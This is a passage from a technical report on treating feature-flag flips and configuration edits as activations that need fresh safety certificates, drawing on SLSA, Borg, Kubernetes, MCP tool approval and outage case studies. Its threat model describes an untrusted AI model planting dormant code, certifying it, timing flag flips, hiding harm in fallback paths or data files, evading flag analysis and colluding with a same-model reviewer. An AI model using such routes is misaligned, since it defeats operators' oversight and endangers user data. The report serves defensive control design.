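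Under a related SLSA rule for source code, the source-control system cancels approvals whenever someone modifies the proposed change, so that an author can't get harmless code approved and then replace it. With `bulk_export`, both proposals stay the same after approval but the surrounding configuration changes, so the gate also needs a rule that cancels approvals when that configuration changes.

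Such a rule can be hard to follow on a busy system. SLSA gives the example of a team trying to merge 60 changes an hour into its main branch, which leaves about one minute to review each change before the branch changes again. Large organisations often use a *merge train*, which merges approved changes as a batch. SLSA acknowledges that nobody can approve the resulting revision in advance, since it depends on what else is in the train. It requires an attestation that the result contains exactly the approved changes, in order, and nothing else. A batch that turned on `bulk_export` and selected an external host would still meet this requirement if both changes had been approved. A gate that handles changes in batches therefore has to check the combined configuration.

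If the certificate contains a formula, the gate can repeat the check almost instantly when it applies the change. The gate could also ignore changes to settings that aren't in the formula, so an edit to a page's colour wouldn't hold up an export change. The consumer would then rely on the analysis used to judge those settings irrelevant.

The version check orders changes to the central store, but machines may pick them up at different times. If a machine fetches the flag and the host separately, it can briefly combine a new value of one with an old value of the other. Delivering the whole configuration as a numbered snapshot avoids that. Two machines may still hold different snapshots for a while, so a machine on version 42 could add export jobs to a queue that a machine on version 43 empties. Either the certificate has to cover such mixtures, or operators must wait for one change to reach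 every machine before they start the next.

### Deployed systems that check before code runs

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024) describes the largest deployed check similar to the gate. Borg schedules programs, called jobs, across Google's machines. The check is meant to stop an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen account, from reaching user data without anyone else's involvement.

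Each service has a policy that sets which code and configuration may run under its identity. By default, the code must come from an agreed location in the source repository, and the build system must have signed a record of the sources, dependencies and build parameters. Configuration supplied at deployment, including command-line flags, must go through the same review as code. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing the credentials that identify the job to other services. The check applies even if the person deploying the job has permission to do so. Withholding the credentials is effective because a job that started without them still could not get data from services that require them.

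The check therefore ties code and flags together, much as an activation gate should, but only for flags supplied at deployment. A job that fetches a value from a flag service at runtime does not go through deployment again, so a later flip would need a separate check. The evidence also mostly shows that the code was reviewed, which doesn't prove that it obeys a particular safety policy under those flags.

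Google also checks running jobs at least once a day for any that no longer conform to their policy, including those deployed through the emergency procedure. It notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with the problem. A daily check suits problems that develop slowly, such as a job still running after its policy changed, but it would be too slow for the export feature, which could send out many records within minutes.

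Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software in containers (packages that hold a program with the files it needs), provides a more general place to put a gate. According to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.35, *admission controllers* check requests to create, modify or delete objects after the system confirms that the requester has permission and before it stores the change. In the first phase, controllers may alter the request, for example by filling in defaults, but in the second they can only accept or reject it. An activation gate belongs in the second phase because the configuration is final by then.

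Administrators decide what Kubernetes checks. The payments company Block found that Kubernetes would run an image (a packaged container) without verifying who had signed it or how it was built, so Block added that verification to its own admission controller. Google Cloud offers a comparable service that runs a container only if it has signed attestations.

Admission control can catch a later flag flip if the flag is stored in a Kubernetes object, because an edit to that object is a request that a controller can examine. Administrators can also write rules that run inside Kubernetes. One could require "flag off, or host internal", which is easiest to check if a single object holds both values. A flip in an external flag service never reaches Kubernetes. Reads also bypass admission control, so a running program can pick up a new value without triggering a check.

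The image-checking controller's settings can weaken it as a gate. The controller sends image names to an outside service for approval, and administrators have to switch it on. In the documentation's sample configuration, it caches an approval for 50 seconds and admits images if the outside service fails. A gate that admits changes when its approval service fails would let through any change that arrived during an outage, and an attacker might be able to cause one. Users can also attach notes to a request, including a claim that an emergency justifies overriding the policy. Kubernetes passes these notes on without validating them, so the outside service has to check whether the emergency is real.

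SLSA mainly covers the early part of a program's life, the path from source to artefact. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), extended it to the writing and review of source code. A verifier can reject an artefact built with unexpected parameters, including flags fixed at build time. In a demonstration of in-toto policies, SLSA (2025) checked attestations from several stages against one end-to-end policy and produced a single signed summary. A consumer could add an attestation about the live configuration to such a chain. But the specification doesn't address unsafe use of a sound package, and it treats packages loaded at run time as separate artefacts with their own threats. According to the specification, its controls also cannot directly stop a producer who intends harm.

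| System | What the check examines | When | A flag flipped later in an outside flag service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's check for Borg | Code, build record and deployment configuration, for one service identity | Before the job starts, then at least daily | Outside the check that Google describes |
| Kubernetes admission control | Whatever administrators' rules examine in the request | Before Kubernetes stores the change | Not seen |
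| SLSA | Source, build parameters and build record of an artefact | When a consumer verifies the artefact | Out of scope |

He and Yu's proposed broker comes closer to closing this gap, because it checks the live system just before each action.

### Who may sign and who may flip

An AI model that could both sign certificates and flip flags could plant dormant code, certify it and turn it on. Removing only one of these powers still leaves a risk. A model that can sign but not flip could certify its own dormant code and wait for an operator to activate it in good faith. A model that can flip but not sign can switch only between certified configurations, but if one of those certificates rests on incomplete tests, the model can choose the configuration and the moment at which the omission matters most. It may know about the omission because it wrote the code. An AI producer should therefore need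 someone else's agreement both to sign a certificate and to flip a flag.

How much the model can still do depends on the kind of certificate. It can safely write a machine-checked proof, as the producer does in Necula and Lee's design. The value of a test record depends on who ran the tests, so the model can suggest tests, but the consumer's own systems should run them and sign the results.

At its strictest level for source code, SLSA requires two people to review every change, even one written by a robot. It also warns that a person who controls several accounts, or a personal account and a robot that can contribute or review code, can write a change under one identity and approve it under another. A company that uses AI agents for review faces a similar problem when the reviewing agent runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code. Whatever led one agent to plant dormant code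 could lead the other to approve it, so it would be prudent to count them as one party even though their accounts are separate.

Exceptions need the same care. In another of SLSA's examples, a project requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by file extension. An attacker avoids the second review by submitting a harmful program with a documentation extension. A gate that skipped flags labelled "cosmetic" would have the same flaw if the code producer chose the labels.

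The gate has its own configuration, including the signing keys it accepts, the channels it monitors, the exceptions it allows and what it does when it can't complete a check. Changing any of these may let code run that could not run before, which makes the change an activation. In Kubernetes, an administrator can switch off an admission controller with a single command-line option. Google treats an edit to a service's policy as a code change that needs review, and SLSA calls for two people to approve changes to the expectations that a verifier checks against. A gate should also check changes to its own settings using the old settings. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a new signing key together with an approval signed by that key.

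The chain of checks has to end with people and machines that the consumer trusts without verifying, such as the administrators of the computer that runs the gate. SLSA describes this as unavoidable and recommends keeping the number of trusted systems small. Requiring two administrators to act together means that one dishonest or deceived administrator cannot compromise the gate alone. It gives no protection if the second person approves everything without looking, a problem that SLSA lists as unaddressed.

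### Asking again when an agent's tools change

Researchers have recently proposed a similar renewal of approval for the outside tools that AI agents use. Agents often reach these tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The operator of an MCP server publishes each tool with a name, a description and a *schema*, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. Once a user approves the tool, the agent can call it on the user's behalf, but the operator may later change the tool, sometimes in the middle of a session.

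*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign each version of a tool's definition. Any change to the tool's function, schema or permissions requires a new signed version, and the user must approve the tool again. This rule is simple and strict, but it interrupts the user even when the provider has only corrected a spelling mistake.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking for approval again only when the new schema gives the agent more freedom. In one of its real examples, a tool that runs commands gained an optional input that selects the command interpreter. The update was compatible by the usual standard, because every old call still worked. But a user who had restricted the commands with one interpreter in mind no longer knew what those restrictions allowed.

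Their rule accepts an update silently only if it can show that no input can take a value the old schema excluded. Users can label some inputs as harmless, but by default the rule relies on no such labels, and it prompts for approval when it cannot decide. This is similar to checking whether a new configuration is inside a certificate's scope, since both checks determine whether the earlier approval already covers what the change would allow.

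Ameur and colleagues compared the rules on 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published over 21 months. Of 580 compatible schema changes, 412 allowed at least one new input value. Most may have been harmless, but at least 76 added or widened an input with real authority, such as one that decides where data goes. The researchers reached that count by reviewing labels that two of them had assigned independently.

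| When the user has to approve again | Requests for approval | Widening compatible changes accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to its schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only when some old calls would stop working | 617 | 412 |
| When an input might take new values | 645 | 0 |

The proposed rule triggered only slightly more approval requests than the compatibility rule, and about half as many as a rule that responds to every schema change. The sample was not random, and a few servers accounted for most of the changes that involved real authority. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that 645 requests could still lead people to approve without reading, and they haven't tested the rule with users.

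A prototype that sits between the agent and the server applies the rule. When an update fails the check, the prototype hides the tool from the agent and refuses calls to it until the user decides. It also checks every call against the approved schema, which added about half a millisecond per call. In staged tests with a scripted agent, it blocked all the attacks that were visible in the schema.

In a benchmark of artificial changes, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that gave the agent more freedom. Ameur and colleagues fixed the flaw, and the new version accepted none of them. In 24 of the 27, the update had removed an input that was previously required or had a stated default. The schema looked smaller, but the server could now choose the value itself. Deleting a line from a settings file can have the same effect, which is another reason for a gate to compare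 the values that the program will use.

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products, including software libraries, applications and a security scanner, and found none that applies such a rule. Six do not request new approval when a schema is widened. The researchers could not tell whether the other two do, but the documentation for those two mentions no such check.

Their rule cannot detect a change in a tool's behavior that leaves its schema the same, as happens when a server's operator flips a feature flag. *ETDI* allows a signed definition to include a digest of the backend's interface description, but that digest would not change either. The user's software has access only to the interface, so an approval can cover the server's flags only if the operator discloses them, as in the signed manifest that Kim and Kang propose.

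## Feature-flag flips

A flag flip doesn't change the deployed program, so a gate has to use the program and the flag's rules to determine which code the flip enables, and for whom.

A flag's purpose affects how long its code stays dormant. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, describe five types. Release flags hide unfinished features and experiment flags compare versions, and developers intend to delete both fairly soon. Operations flags let staff turn off a feature that causes problems, permission flags give some customers extra functions, and development flags help with debugging. These three types can stay for years. A permission flag is usually on for some customers and off for others, so both code paths stay live.

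### How a flip takes effect

Developers can write a flag's value into the source, but then changing it requires a new release. Alternatively, they can keep it in a flag service, which stores a few rules for each flag and sends them to every running copy of the program. The program keeps the rules in memory and applies them each time it reads the flag:

```
function is_on(flag, customer):
    rules = cached_rules[flag]                # may be out of date
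    if customer.id in rules.testers:          return true
    if customer.country in rules.excluded:    return false
    return bucket(flag, customer.id) < rules.percentage
```

The `bucket` function turns the flag's name and the customer's identifier into a number from 0 to 99. The number looks random but is always the same for a given customer. At 25%, about a quarter of customers get the feature, and they keep it as the percentage rises.

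Staff at GitLab, which makes software development tools, set such percentages by typing a command in Slack. GitLab's *Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags* also describes an older option that turns a feature on for a percentage of the time. GitLab has deprecated it in favour of percentages of "actors", such as users. Under the older option, the flag's value is chosen at random each time it is read, so a program that reads it twice during one request may run the new code first and then the old code. Tests that keep the flag on or off throughout would never produce that sequence.

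With percentage rollouts, several configurations are also live at once. If two flags are each on for an independently chosen 25% of customers, about 6% of customers have both features, 38% have one and 56% have neither. A gate has to check that the certificate's scope includes every combination the rules allow. If customers share stored data, such as a queue of export jobs, the certificate also has to cover data produced under one customer's configuration and consumed under another's.

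Raising a flag from 0% to 1% of customers activates the new code. An increase from 25% to 50% usually enables no new code, although the added customers may have data that the tests did not include. At 100% the old path becomes dormant, so an operator who later lowers the flag to 99% reactivates it.

Some flips happen without an operator. A program that starts while the flag service is unreachable typically falls back on default values in its own code, so an outage can reverse many flips at once. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found that setting a default for each flag is common practice. A gate cannot block flips caused by an outage, so the consumer needs a certificate for the configuration in which every flag has its default value.

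A new value may also fail to reach every part of a running program. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *ConfTainter*, report on 75 bugs in software that lets operators change settings live. In 45% of them, the program did not update variables that depended on the setting, so part of it carried on as before. The researchers' test starts the program once with the new value and once with the old value, switches the second run to the new value, and compares the related variables. It detected 31 of 33 known bugs and found five new ones. A gate could run the same comparison before a flip. If the two runs differ, a certificate for a program started with the new value does not describe the one already running.

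For an ordinary flag flip, GitLab lets only permitted accounts make the change and tells staff to try the feature on a test site first. That site has a smaller database and no regular traffic, and GitLab warns that it gives only a very rough estimate of how a feature will behave. GitLab's *Feature flag controls* adds that staff should check for serious incidents before any flip, because a change during an incident makes diagnosis harder. These are sensible rules about who may flip a flag and when, but only the test-site trial produces evidence about the enabled code, and none of these steps ties that evidence to a safety policy.

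### Finding the enabled code

Suppose the AI model's export feature also changes a network setting that the whole program shares:

```
# export file
if flags.on("bulk_export"):
    network.strict = false
    start_export()

# sharing file, written months earlier
if network.strict:
    require_internal(host)
send(record, host)
```

While the flag is off, `network.strict` is true, and the older sharing feature checks that a host is internal before sending it a record. Once the flag is on, `network.strict` is false, and the sharing feature sends records to any host. Turning the flag off again does not restore the check, because `network.strict` stays false until the program restarts.

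To find all this, an analysis has to start from every place that reads the flag. *TS-Detector* (Rahman, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses text patterns to find flags, starting from the file that declares them. In one project, a manual search found 314 cases of a flag used in several components, and the tool found 299 of them. In another, the tool reported 13 cases of nested flags, but only 2 were real, because the project declares its flags alongside ordinary constants that look the same. A producer could hide a use of the flag from such a search by assembling its name from two pieces of text at run time. The consumer can prevent this by accepting only code that writes flag names in full.

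From each reading, the analysis follows *control flow*, which means finding everything that the branch can go on to run. *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (2017) uses a tool that does this for features chosen when developers compile a program. For each function call, the tool computes which features must be on or off for the call to happen. Lillack, Kastner and Bodden (2018), in *Tracking Load-Time Configuration Options*, do something similar for settings that a program loads at start-up. Their tool maps each fragment of code to the configurations under which it may run. With such a map, a gate can find what a flip makes reachable:

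```
newly reachable = fragments whose condition is false before the flip
                  and true after it
```

In the export example, the result would include `start_export` and any functions that only it calls, but not the sharing feature, which could already run before the flip.

Finding the sharing feature requires following *data flow*, the movement of values between variables. Wang and colleagues examined 600 options in six widely used server programs and found four ways in which an option can affect a program:

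| Effect of the option | Example | Share of options |
|---|---|---|
| The program copies its value or calculates with it | A file server computes the size of each transfer from it | 100% |
| A branch that tests it changes another variable | A MySQL logging option sets a marker that code in another file reads | 34.2% |
| A branch that tests it decides whether code runs | The web server Nginx chooses how to send a file | 59.0% |
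| It changes how often code runs | A PostgreSQL option delays each pass through a loop | 14.2% |

Like the MySQL option, `bulk_export` acts through a shared variable. Existing tools often ignore effects that pass through shared variables because tracking them can produce too many false alarms. Wang and colleagues found the tracking manageable for configuration options, which on average changed only three variables within a branch.

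The analysis then subtracts code that could already run. `send(record, host)` ran before the flip, but it still belongs to the enabled code and needs new evidence because the flip changes where it can send records. Subtracting line by line would remove it.

Errors in the map also matter more for the subtraction than for the search. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, often overestimates what can run, as *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* acknowledges. Overestimating what can run after the flip causes some unnecessary checking, but overestimating what could run before it may lead the gate to subtract code that has never run and that nobody has tested. The gate should therefore subtract only code that an existing certificate covers for the same possible inputs and stored values.

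Wang and colleagues tested their tool on 100 options in five systems, after tracing the options' effects by hand. The tool missed 36 of 621 affected statements and 8 of 178 affected blocks of code. It also wrongly reported 24 statements and 4 blocks as affected. Most of the misses involved external libraries, whose source the tool doesn't analyse, or pointers (variables that hold the memory address of other data). The false reports arose partly because the tool can't tell which paths through the code are possible. The developers of the tested systems were not trying to evade analysis. An untrusted producer could deliberately pass a flag's effect through a library or a chain of pointers, so the tool might miss far more in that producer's code.

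*Who is in Charge here?* (2025) traced settings in ten large systems with ConfTainter and a similar tool for Java, and stopped following a setting once it reached a conditional branch or an external function. That was enough for the study, but a recertification gate has to do most of its analysis from that branch onward.

Program size also limits the analysis. In *ConfigCrusher*, Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (2019) tracked options through Java programs to decide which configurations to measure for speed. In their worked example, a program with ten on-off options needed 4 runs instead of 1,024. But they evaluated the method only on fairly small programs, because precise data-flow analysis is hard to scale. When an analysis cannot finish, the gate cannot determine what the flip enables, so the consumer has to test the whole program under the new configuration.

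### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 shows how a flag can enable forgotten code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight ran an order router on eight servers. The router received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and filled each one by sending one or more "child" orders to outside trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, and the move left the function with no way to stop once a parent order was full.

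In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. From 27 July, Knight installed the code a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

The programme opened on 1 August, and orders began to arrive with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

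While trying to stop this, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This returned the servers to the old code, which still contained Power Peg. Because incoming orders still carried the flag, the rollback activated Power Peg on all seven.

A gate that examined only the new release would have approved the flag. The effect of the flag depended on what each server was running:

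| Code on the server | Flag "no" | Flag "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| New release | Neither function runs | The retail code runs |
| Old release | Neither function runs | Power Peg runs without a working counter |

A certificate for the new release with the flag set to "yes" does not cover the old release with the same flag value. To catch the mistake, a gate would have had to compare the program on each server with the certificate before any flagged order arrived, because the harm began with the first orders. Knight had also installed the code in stages over several days but had not activated it in stages, so the gradual installation gave no warning about the flag.

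Even if Knight had certified Power Peg while the function was in use, the 2005 edit changed the program, so the certificate would have lapsed and could not have been used to approve the eighth server. Recertifying the program would have required testing whether the router stops when it has filled an order, and that test would have exposed the fault. The SEC also concluded that retesting in 2005 could have revealed it.

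The right place for the gate is less obvious, because the flag came with each order and not from a flag service. Knight could have made the system that attached the flag withhold it until all eight servers had the new release. Or each server could have kept a list of the flag values its certificate covered and rejected orders with any other value. That list would also have protected Knight during the rollback, provided that removing the new code also restored the old list. Staff would then have seen rejected orders instead of unwanted trades.

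A new flag name would probably have prevented this accident, since the old release would have had no code that responded to it. A consumer can make it a rule to refuse any patch that gives an existing flag a new meaning while some machine still runs code that uses the old meaning. This rule matters more when the producer is untrusted, because an AI model could deliberately propose reusing a flag and describe the change as tidying up.

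Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls "to prevent the activation of code no longer intended for use" and treated this as a breach of its rule on risk controls for brokers with direct market access. It also noted that Knight had no written protocol for unused code, such as a requirement to test it after changing it. These findings support checks at activation, although the SEC named simpler remedies, including double-checking the installation.

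### Switching off is also an activation

On 5 December 2025, a change meant only to turn off an internal testing tool caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, by increasing how much of each web request the company's firewall could examine. The testing tool could not handle the larger size, and customers did not depend on it, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

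The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run a second set of rules. The engineers disabled this rule with a kill switch, following the standard procedure. Cloudflare had used the kill switch in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the second set of rules, then reached code that worked roughly like this:

```
if rule.action is "execute":
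    rule.execute.results = results of the second set of rules
```

The program failed when it tried to use `rule.execute`, which did not exist because the firewall had skipped the rule. The fault had been in the code for many years. Affected sites returned an error for almost every request until Cloudflare reversed the change, about 25 minutes after making it. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

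Cloudflare was rolling out the larger request size gradually, but the kill switch used a separate system that reached every server within seconds. The company was already reviewing that system after an outage in November.

The faulty line must have run without trouble while the testing tool was on, so a gate that looked only for newly reachable lines would have missed it. The data reaching the line had changed, because an "execute" rule arrived without its results for the first time. The same problem arises with `send(record, host)` in the export example.

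One request from an affected site was enough to trigger the fault, so even a simple test could have caught it if run on Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that handles requests. Cloudflare was replacing that proxy with a new one, written in another language, which did not have the fault, so a test there would have passed. Only customers on the older proxy who used a particular set of firewall rules lost service. As at Knight, the same change had different effects on different machines.

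Some code runs only when a flag is off. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) quotes an example from Kubernetes. When the flag for a storage feature is off, Kubernetes clears a field in incoming storage requests unless the field is already in use. An operator who turned the feature off would therefore activate the code that clears the field.

An untrusted producer could take advantage of this by putting harmful code in a fallback path. That code might get very little scrutiny, because operators often turn features off in a hurry and expect the change to reduce risk. The consumer can certify the switched-off configurations ahead of time. If staff use one kill switch at a time, fifty switches lead from the current configuration to only fifty others. The gate then needs only a quick look-up in an emergency, even if the consumer also allows some exemptions. These certificates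 need renewing as the live configuration changes, because each switch then leads to a different configuration.

### How long flags stay in the code

Power Peg was dormant for about nine years. Tërnava studied how long flags normally last in two large open-source projects, Kubernetes and GitLab's own software, using their development histories up to August 2025.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
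| Period studied | About 8.5 years | About 5 years |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags in the code at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Flags that had outlasted every removed flag | 8 | 25 |

On average, Kubernetes added about 34% more feature flags each month than it removed, and GitLab added about 13% more. The totals keep growing even though both projects intend their flags to be temporary and Kubernetes developers write planned removal dates next to some of them.

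Tërnava calls the remaining flags "active", meaning that they are still in the source, whether on or off. The Kubernetes storage flag, for example, is on by default in the version Tërnava quotes, and its definition locks it on, so operators cannot flip it. The counts therefore don't measure how much code is dormant. Likewise, a flag's lifespan is only an upper limit on how long it kept code dormant, and the code may have been running for most of that time.

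One Kubernetes flag probably stayed dormant for years. It controls whether the system may scale a service down to zero running copies, and it had spent more than 2,353 days in "alpha", an early stage in which Kubernetes normally leaves features off by default.

Flag lifetimes in the two projects look much more alike when measured in releases. Kubernetes releases a new version about every quarter and GitLab every month, and in both a typical flag lasts for about six releases. Because a new build normally voids old certificates, a consumer who obtains a certificate when a flag first appears would have to renew it several times before developers remove the flag. If nobody renews it while the flag is off, an operator who turns the flag on is relying on evidence about an older program, as Knight would have been with any test of Power Peg from before 2005.

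Both projects use only on-off flags and develop their software in public. Tërnava cautions that other projects may differ. The growing use of AI in software development could also change how quickly flags accumulate.

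## Configuration edits

A feature flag usually has two values, so a consumer can list what a flip might do. But a setting such as `export_host` can hold any machine name, including one that did not exist when anyone last tested the program. No one can check every possible value in advance, so the gate will often be checking a value for the first time.

Some settings also contain small programs. Suppose the export feature reads a list of routing rules, and one rule sends customer 4471's records to a different host. The source code contains only a harmless-looking interpreter for these rules, and the instruction that breaks the safety policy is in a data file. An AI model that can edit both could put the harmful part wherever reviewers look less closely.

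Edits are also frequent. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes thousands of engineers updating the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Later researchers citing its data add that configuration changes outpaced code changes, that about half revised only two lines, and that they caused 16% of service-level incidents. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now handles several sets of changes per second at peak, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, and an edit can reach more than a million servers within seconds.

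### Four levels of check

A gate can check a proposed value in four ways, each of which takes more work than the one before:

| Check | What it establishes | For a new `export_host` |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The value is well formed | It is a valid machine name |
| Permitted range | A written rule allows the value | It is on the list of internal machines |
| Running the real code | The program behaved properly in the cases tried | A trial export sent its test records only to that machine |
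| Proof | A property holds in every case under the resulting configuration | No request can make the exporter send a record outside |

Format and range checks take almost no time and catch many mistakes. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) cites Facebook's finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind its high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typos. By contrast, *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) analysed hundreds of incidents and found that trivial mistakes rarely caused them, which it attributes to the review and validation that large companies already require. The remaining failures typically came from valid values that exposed an old bug, or from values that broke a constraint nobody had written down.

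Neither kind of failure can be detected from the value alone. A format or range check compares the value with somebody's description of what the code can handle, and that description may be missing or wrong.

### Google Cloud's blank fields

Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, a program that helps check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Copies of it run in every region and read their policies from regional databases. On 12 June 2025 a single policy change crashed Service Control worldwide. Ventrata, a company whose checkouts the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

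On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region and saw no failures, because the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. The code had an off switch but no feature flag, and it did not handle missing values.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change entered the database with some fields unintentionally blank. Quotas apply globally, so the databases copied the change to every region within seconds. Service Control then ran the new code on the blank fields, followed a null pointer and crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

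Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the off switch within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover because the restarting copies all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it.

A database record activated the new code, which had been dormant for two weeks. The careful regional release therefore gave no evidence about that code, much as Knight Capital's gradual installation gave no warning about Power Peg.

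A format check that rejected blank fields would have stopped the record, but a developer who forgets to handle blank fields may well forget to write that check too. Loading the record into a test copy of Service Control and sending it some requests would probably have exposed the fault, even if nobody had foreseen it.

Google concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. But if Google had turned the flag on everywhere before the first such policy change arrived, the same outage would have happened. A gate that treated the policy change itself as an activation would not depend on which came first.

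Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since at worst some customers use more than their share. But a check on where customer records may go should refuse requests when it breaks.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first input

On 19 July 2024, a new data file for CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor crashed Windows computers that received it, even though a CrowdStrike validator had checked and approved its content. The sensor is security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file caused the crashes.

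The sensor includes an interpreter for detection rules. CrowdStrike delivers the rules in what it calls channel files, which lets it respond to new attacks without releasing new sensor code. Each rule contains patterns for the interpreter to compare with facts about an event on the machine. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which programs communicate. A definitions file gave this type 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 inputs:

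```
sensor code:      supplies inputs 1 to 20

earlier rules:    field 21 accepts anything      input 21 makes no difference
rule of 19 July:  field 21 must match a pattern  sensor tries to read input 21
```

The mismatch lasted about five months without causing trouble. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and every rule in them had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in the 21st field. The first rules it sent to customers also had a wildcard there.

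On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. Its Content Validator had checked both against the definitions file, and they were correct by that file's definitions. On customers' machines, the interpreter looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, found a value that was not a valid memory address and tried to read from it. Ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

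CrowdStrike also puts each new Windows release of the sensor through Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which requires tests with the latest channel files. These tests gave no direct evidence about the 19 July file, which did not exist yet. In this report's terms, the certificate's scope included the sensor code with the content used in the tests, and CrowdStrike then changed that content without repeating the certification.

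CrowdStrike correctly describes this content as configuration data, not code or a kernel driver, but the file still determined which memory the driver tried to read. A rule that requires certificates for code but not for data would have exempted the change that caused the crash.

CrowdStrike's build tool now checks that the number of inputs matches the definition, its validator checks for rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies, and the company tests every new rule before release. The interpreter also now checks that an input exists before reading it. This last repair covers the most configurations, because it prevents this kind of crash whatever a channel file contains, even if an attacker wrote it. Linux requires the same check in eBPF programs.

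The company also began releasing new rules in stages, as Google has promised to do with its policy data.

### Running the code that will use the value

Checking a configuration edit by running the real program requires no separate description of the program, but the program may not use the new value for a long time. For example, a setting that controls how a backup machine takes over has no effect until the main machine fails. Xu and colleagues call a mistake in such a setting a *latent configuration error*. At one large storage company, these errors made up just under half of customers' configuration problems but three-quarters of the severe ones.

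In one example, the configuration file for Squid, a web proxy, gave the path of a helper program that did not exist. Squid started normally and ran for days because it needed the helper only when rotating its log files. It then hung for more than seven hours, and engineers took 48 hours to find the cause. Squid's developers responded by adding a start-up check that the file exists, but this check would still accept a file of the wrong type or one that Squid has no permission to run.

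Many programs have no dedicated start-up check for some of their settings. Xu and colleagues studied reliability settings, such as those for backup and error handling, in six widely used systems. The share of these settings with no such check ranged from 14% in the database MySQL to 93% in HDFS, which stores files across many machines.

The tool PCheck detects latent configuration errors before the program uses the faulty settings. It analyses the source code to find the instructions that will eventually use each setting, and copies them into a checker that runs when the program starts. It supplies the other values those instructions need, where it can work them out from the source, and rewrites the instructions so that running them early has no side effects. If they produce an exception or an error code, PCheck reports the setting. In a test on 58 real latent errors, 37 of them previously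 unknown, it detected more than 75%.

PCheck looks for bad values. In 2020 Sun and colleagues published a method that also finds bugs in the code that a good value exposes. Mature projects already have thousands of tests, but these normally run under default settings or values written into the test. The researchers convert them into *ctests*, which run with the values that an operator is about to deploy:

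1. They alter the functions through which the program reads its settings, so that a test receives the proposed values.
2. They run each existing test and record which settings it reads.
3. They exclude any setting that the test itself fixes, because the test was written for that value.
4. They try up to three other valid values for each remaining setting. If the test fails only because it assumed the default, it cannot check that setting.

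When someone proposes an edit, the system runs the ctests that read at least one of the edited settings. The tests use the proposed values for the edited settings and the current production values for the rest.

One reproduced failure began when an operator of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, turned on its authorisation checks. Changing the value from "false" to "true" passes any format or range check, but it made Hadoop run a branch of code with an undiscovered bug. Hadoop then rejected a legitimate maintenance request because it did not recognise the request's type. A ctest made from an existing test catches this bug before deployment.

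Sun and colleagues generated 7,974 ctests for five systems and tried them on 64 failures that users had reported. They used only tests that already existed in the version that failed.

| Method | Bad values detected (of 51) | Bugs exposed by valid values (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| A checker for simple type errors | At most 3 | 0 |
| PCheck | At most 41 | 0 |
| Ctests, generated automatically | 41 | 10 |
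| Ctests, some adjusted by hand | 51 | 11 |

The two missed bugs were in a script and a method that no test ran. Generating the ctests also revealed 14 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which had been in the code for more than five years.

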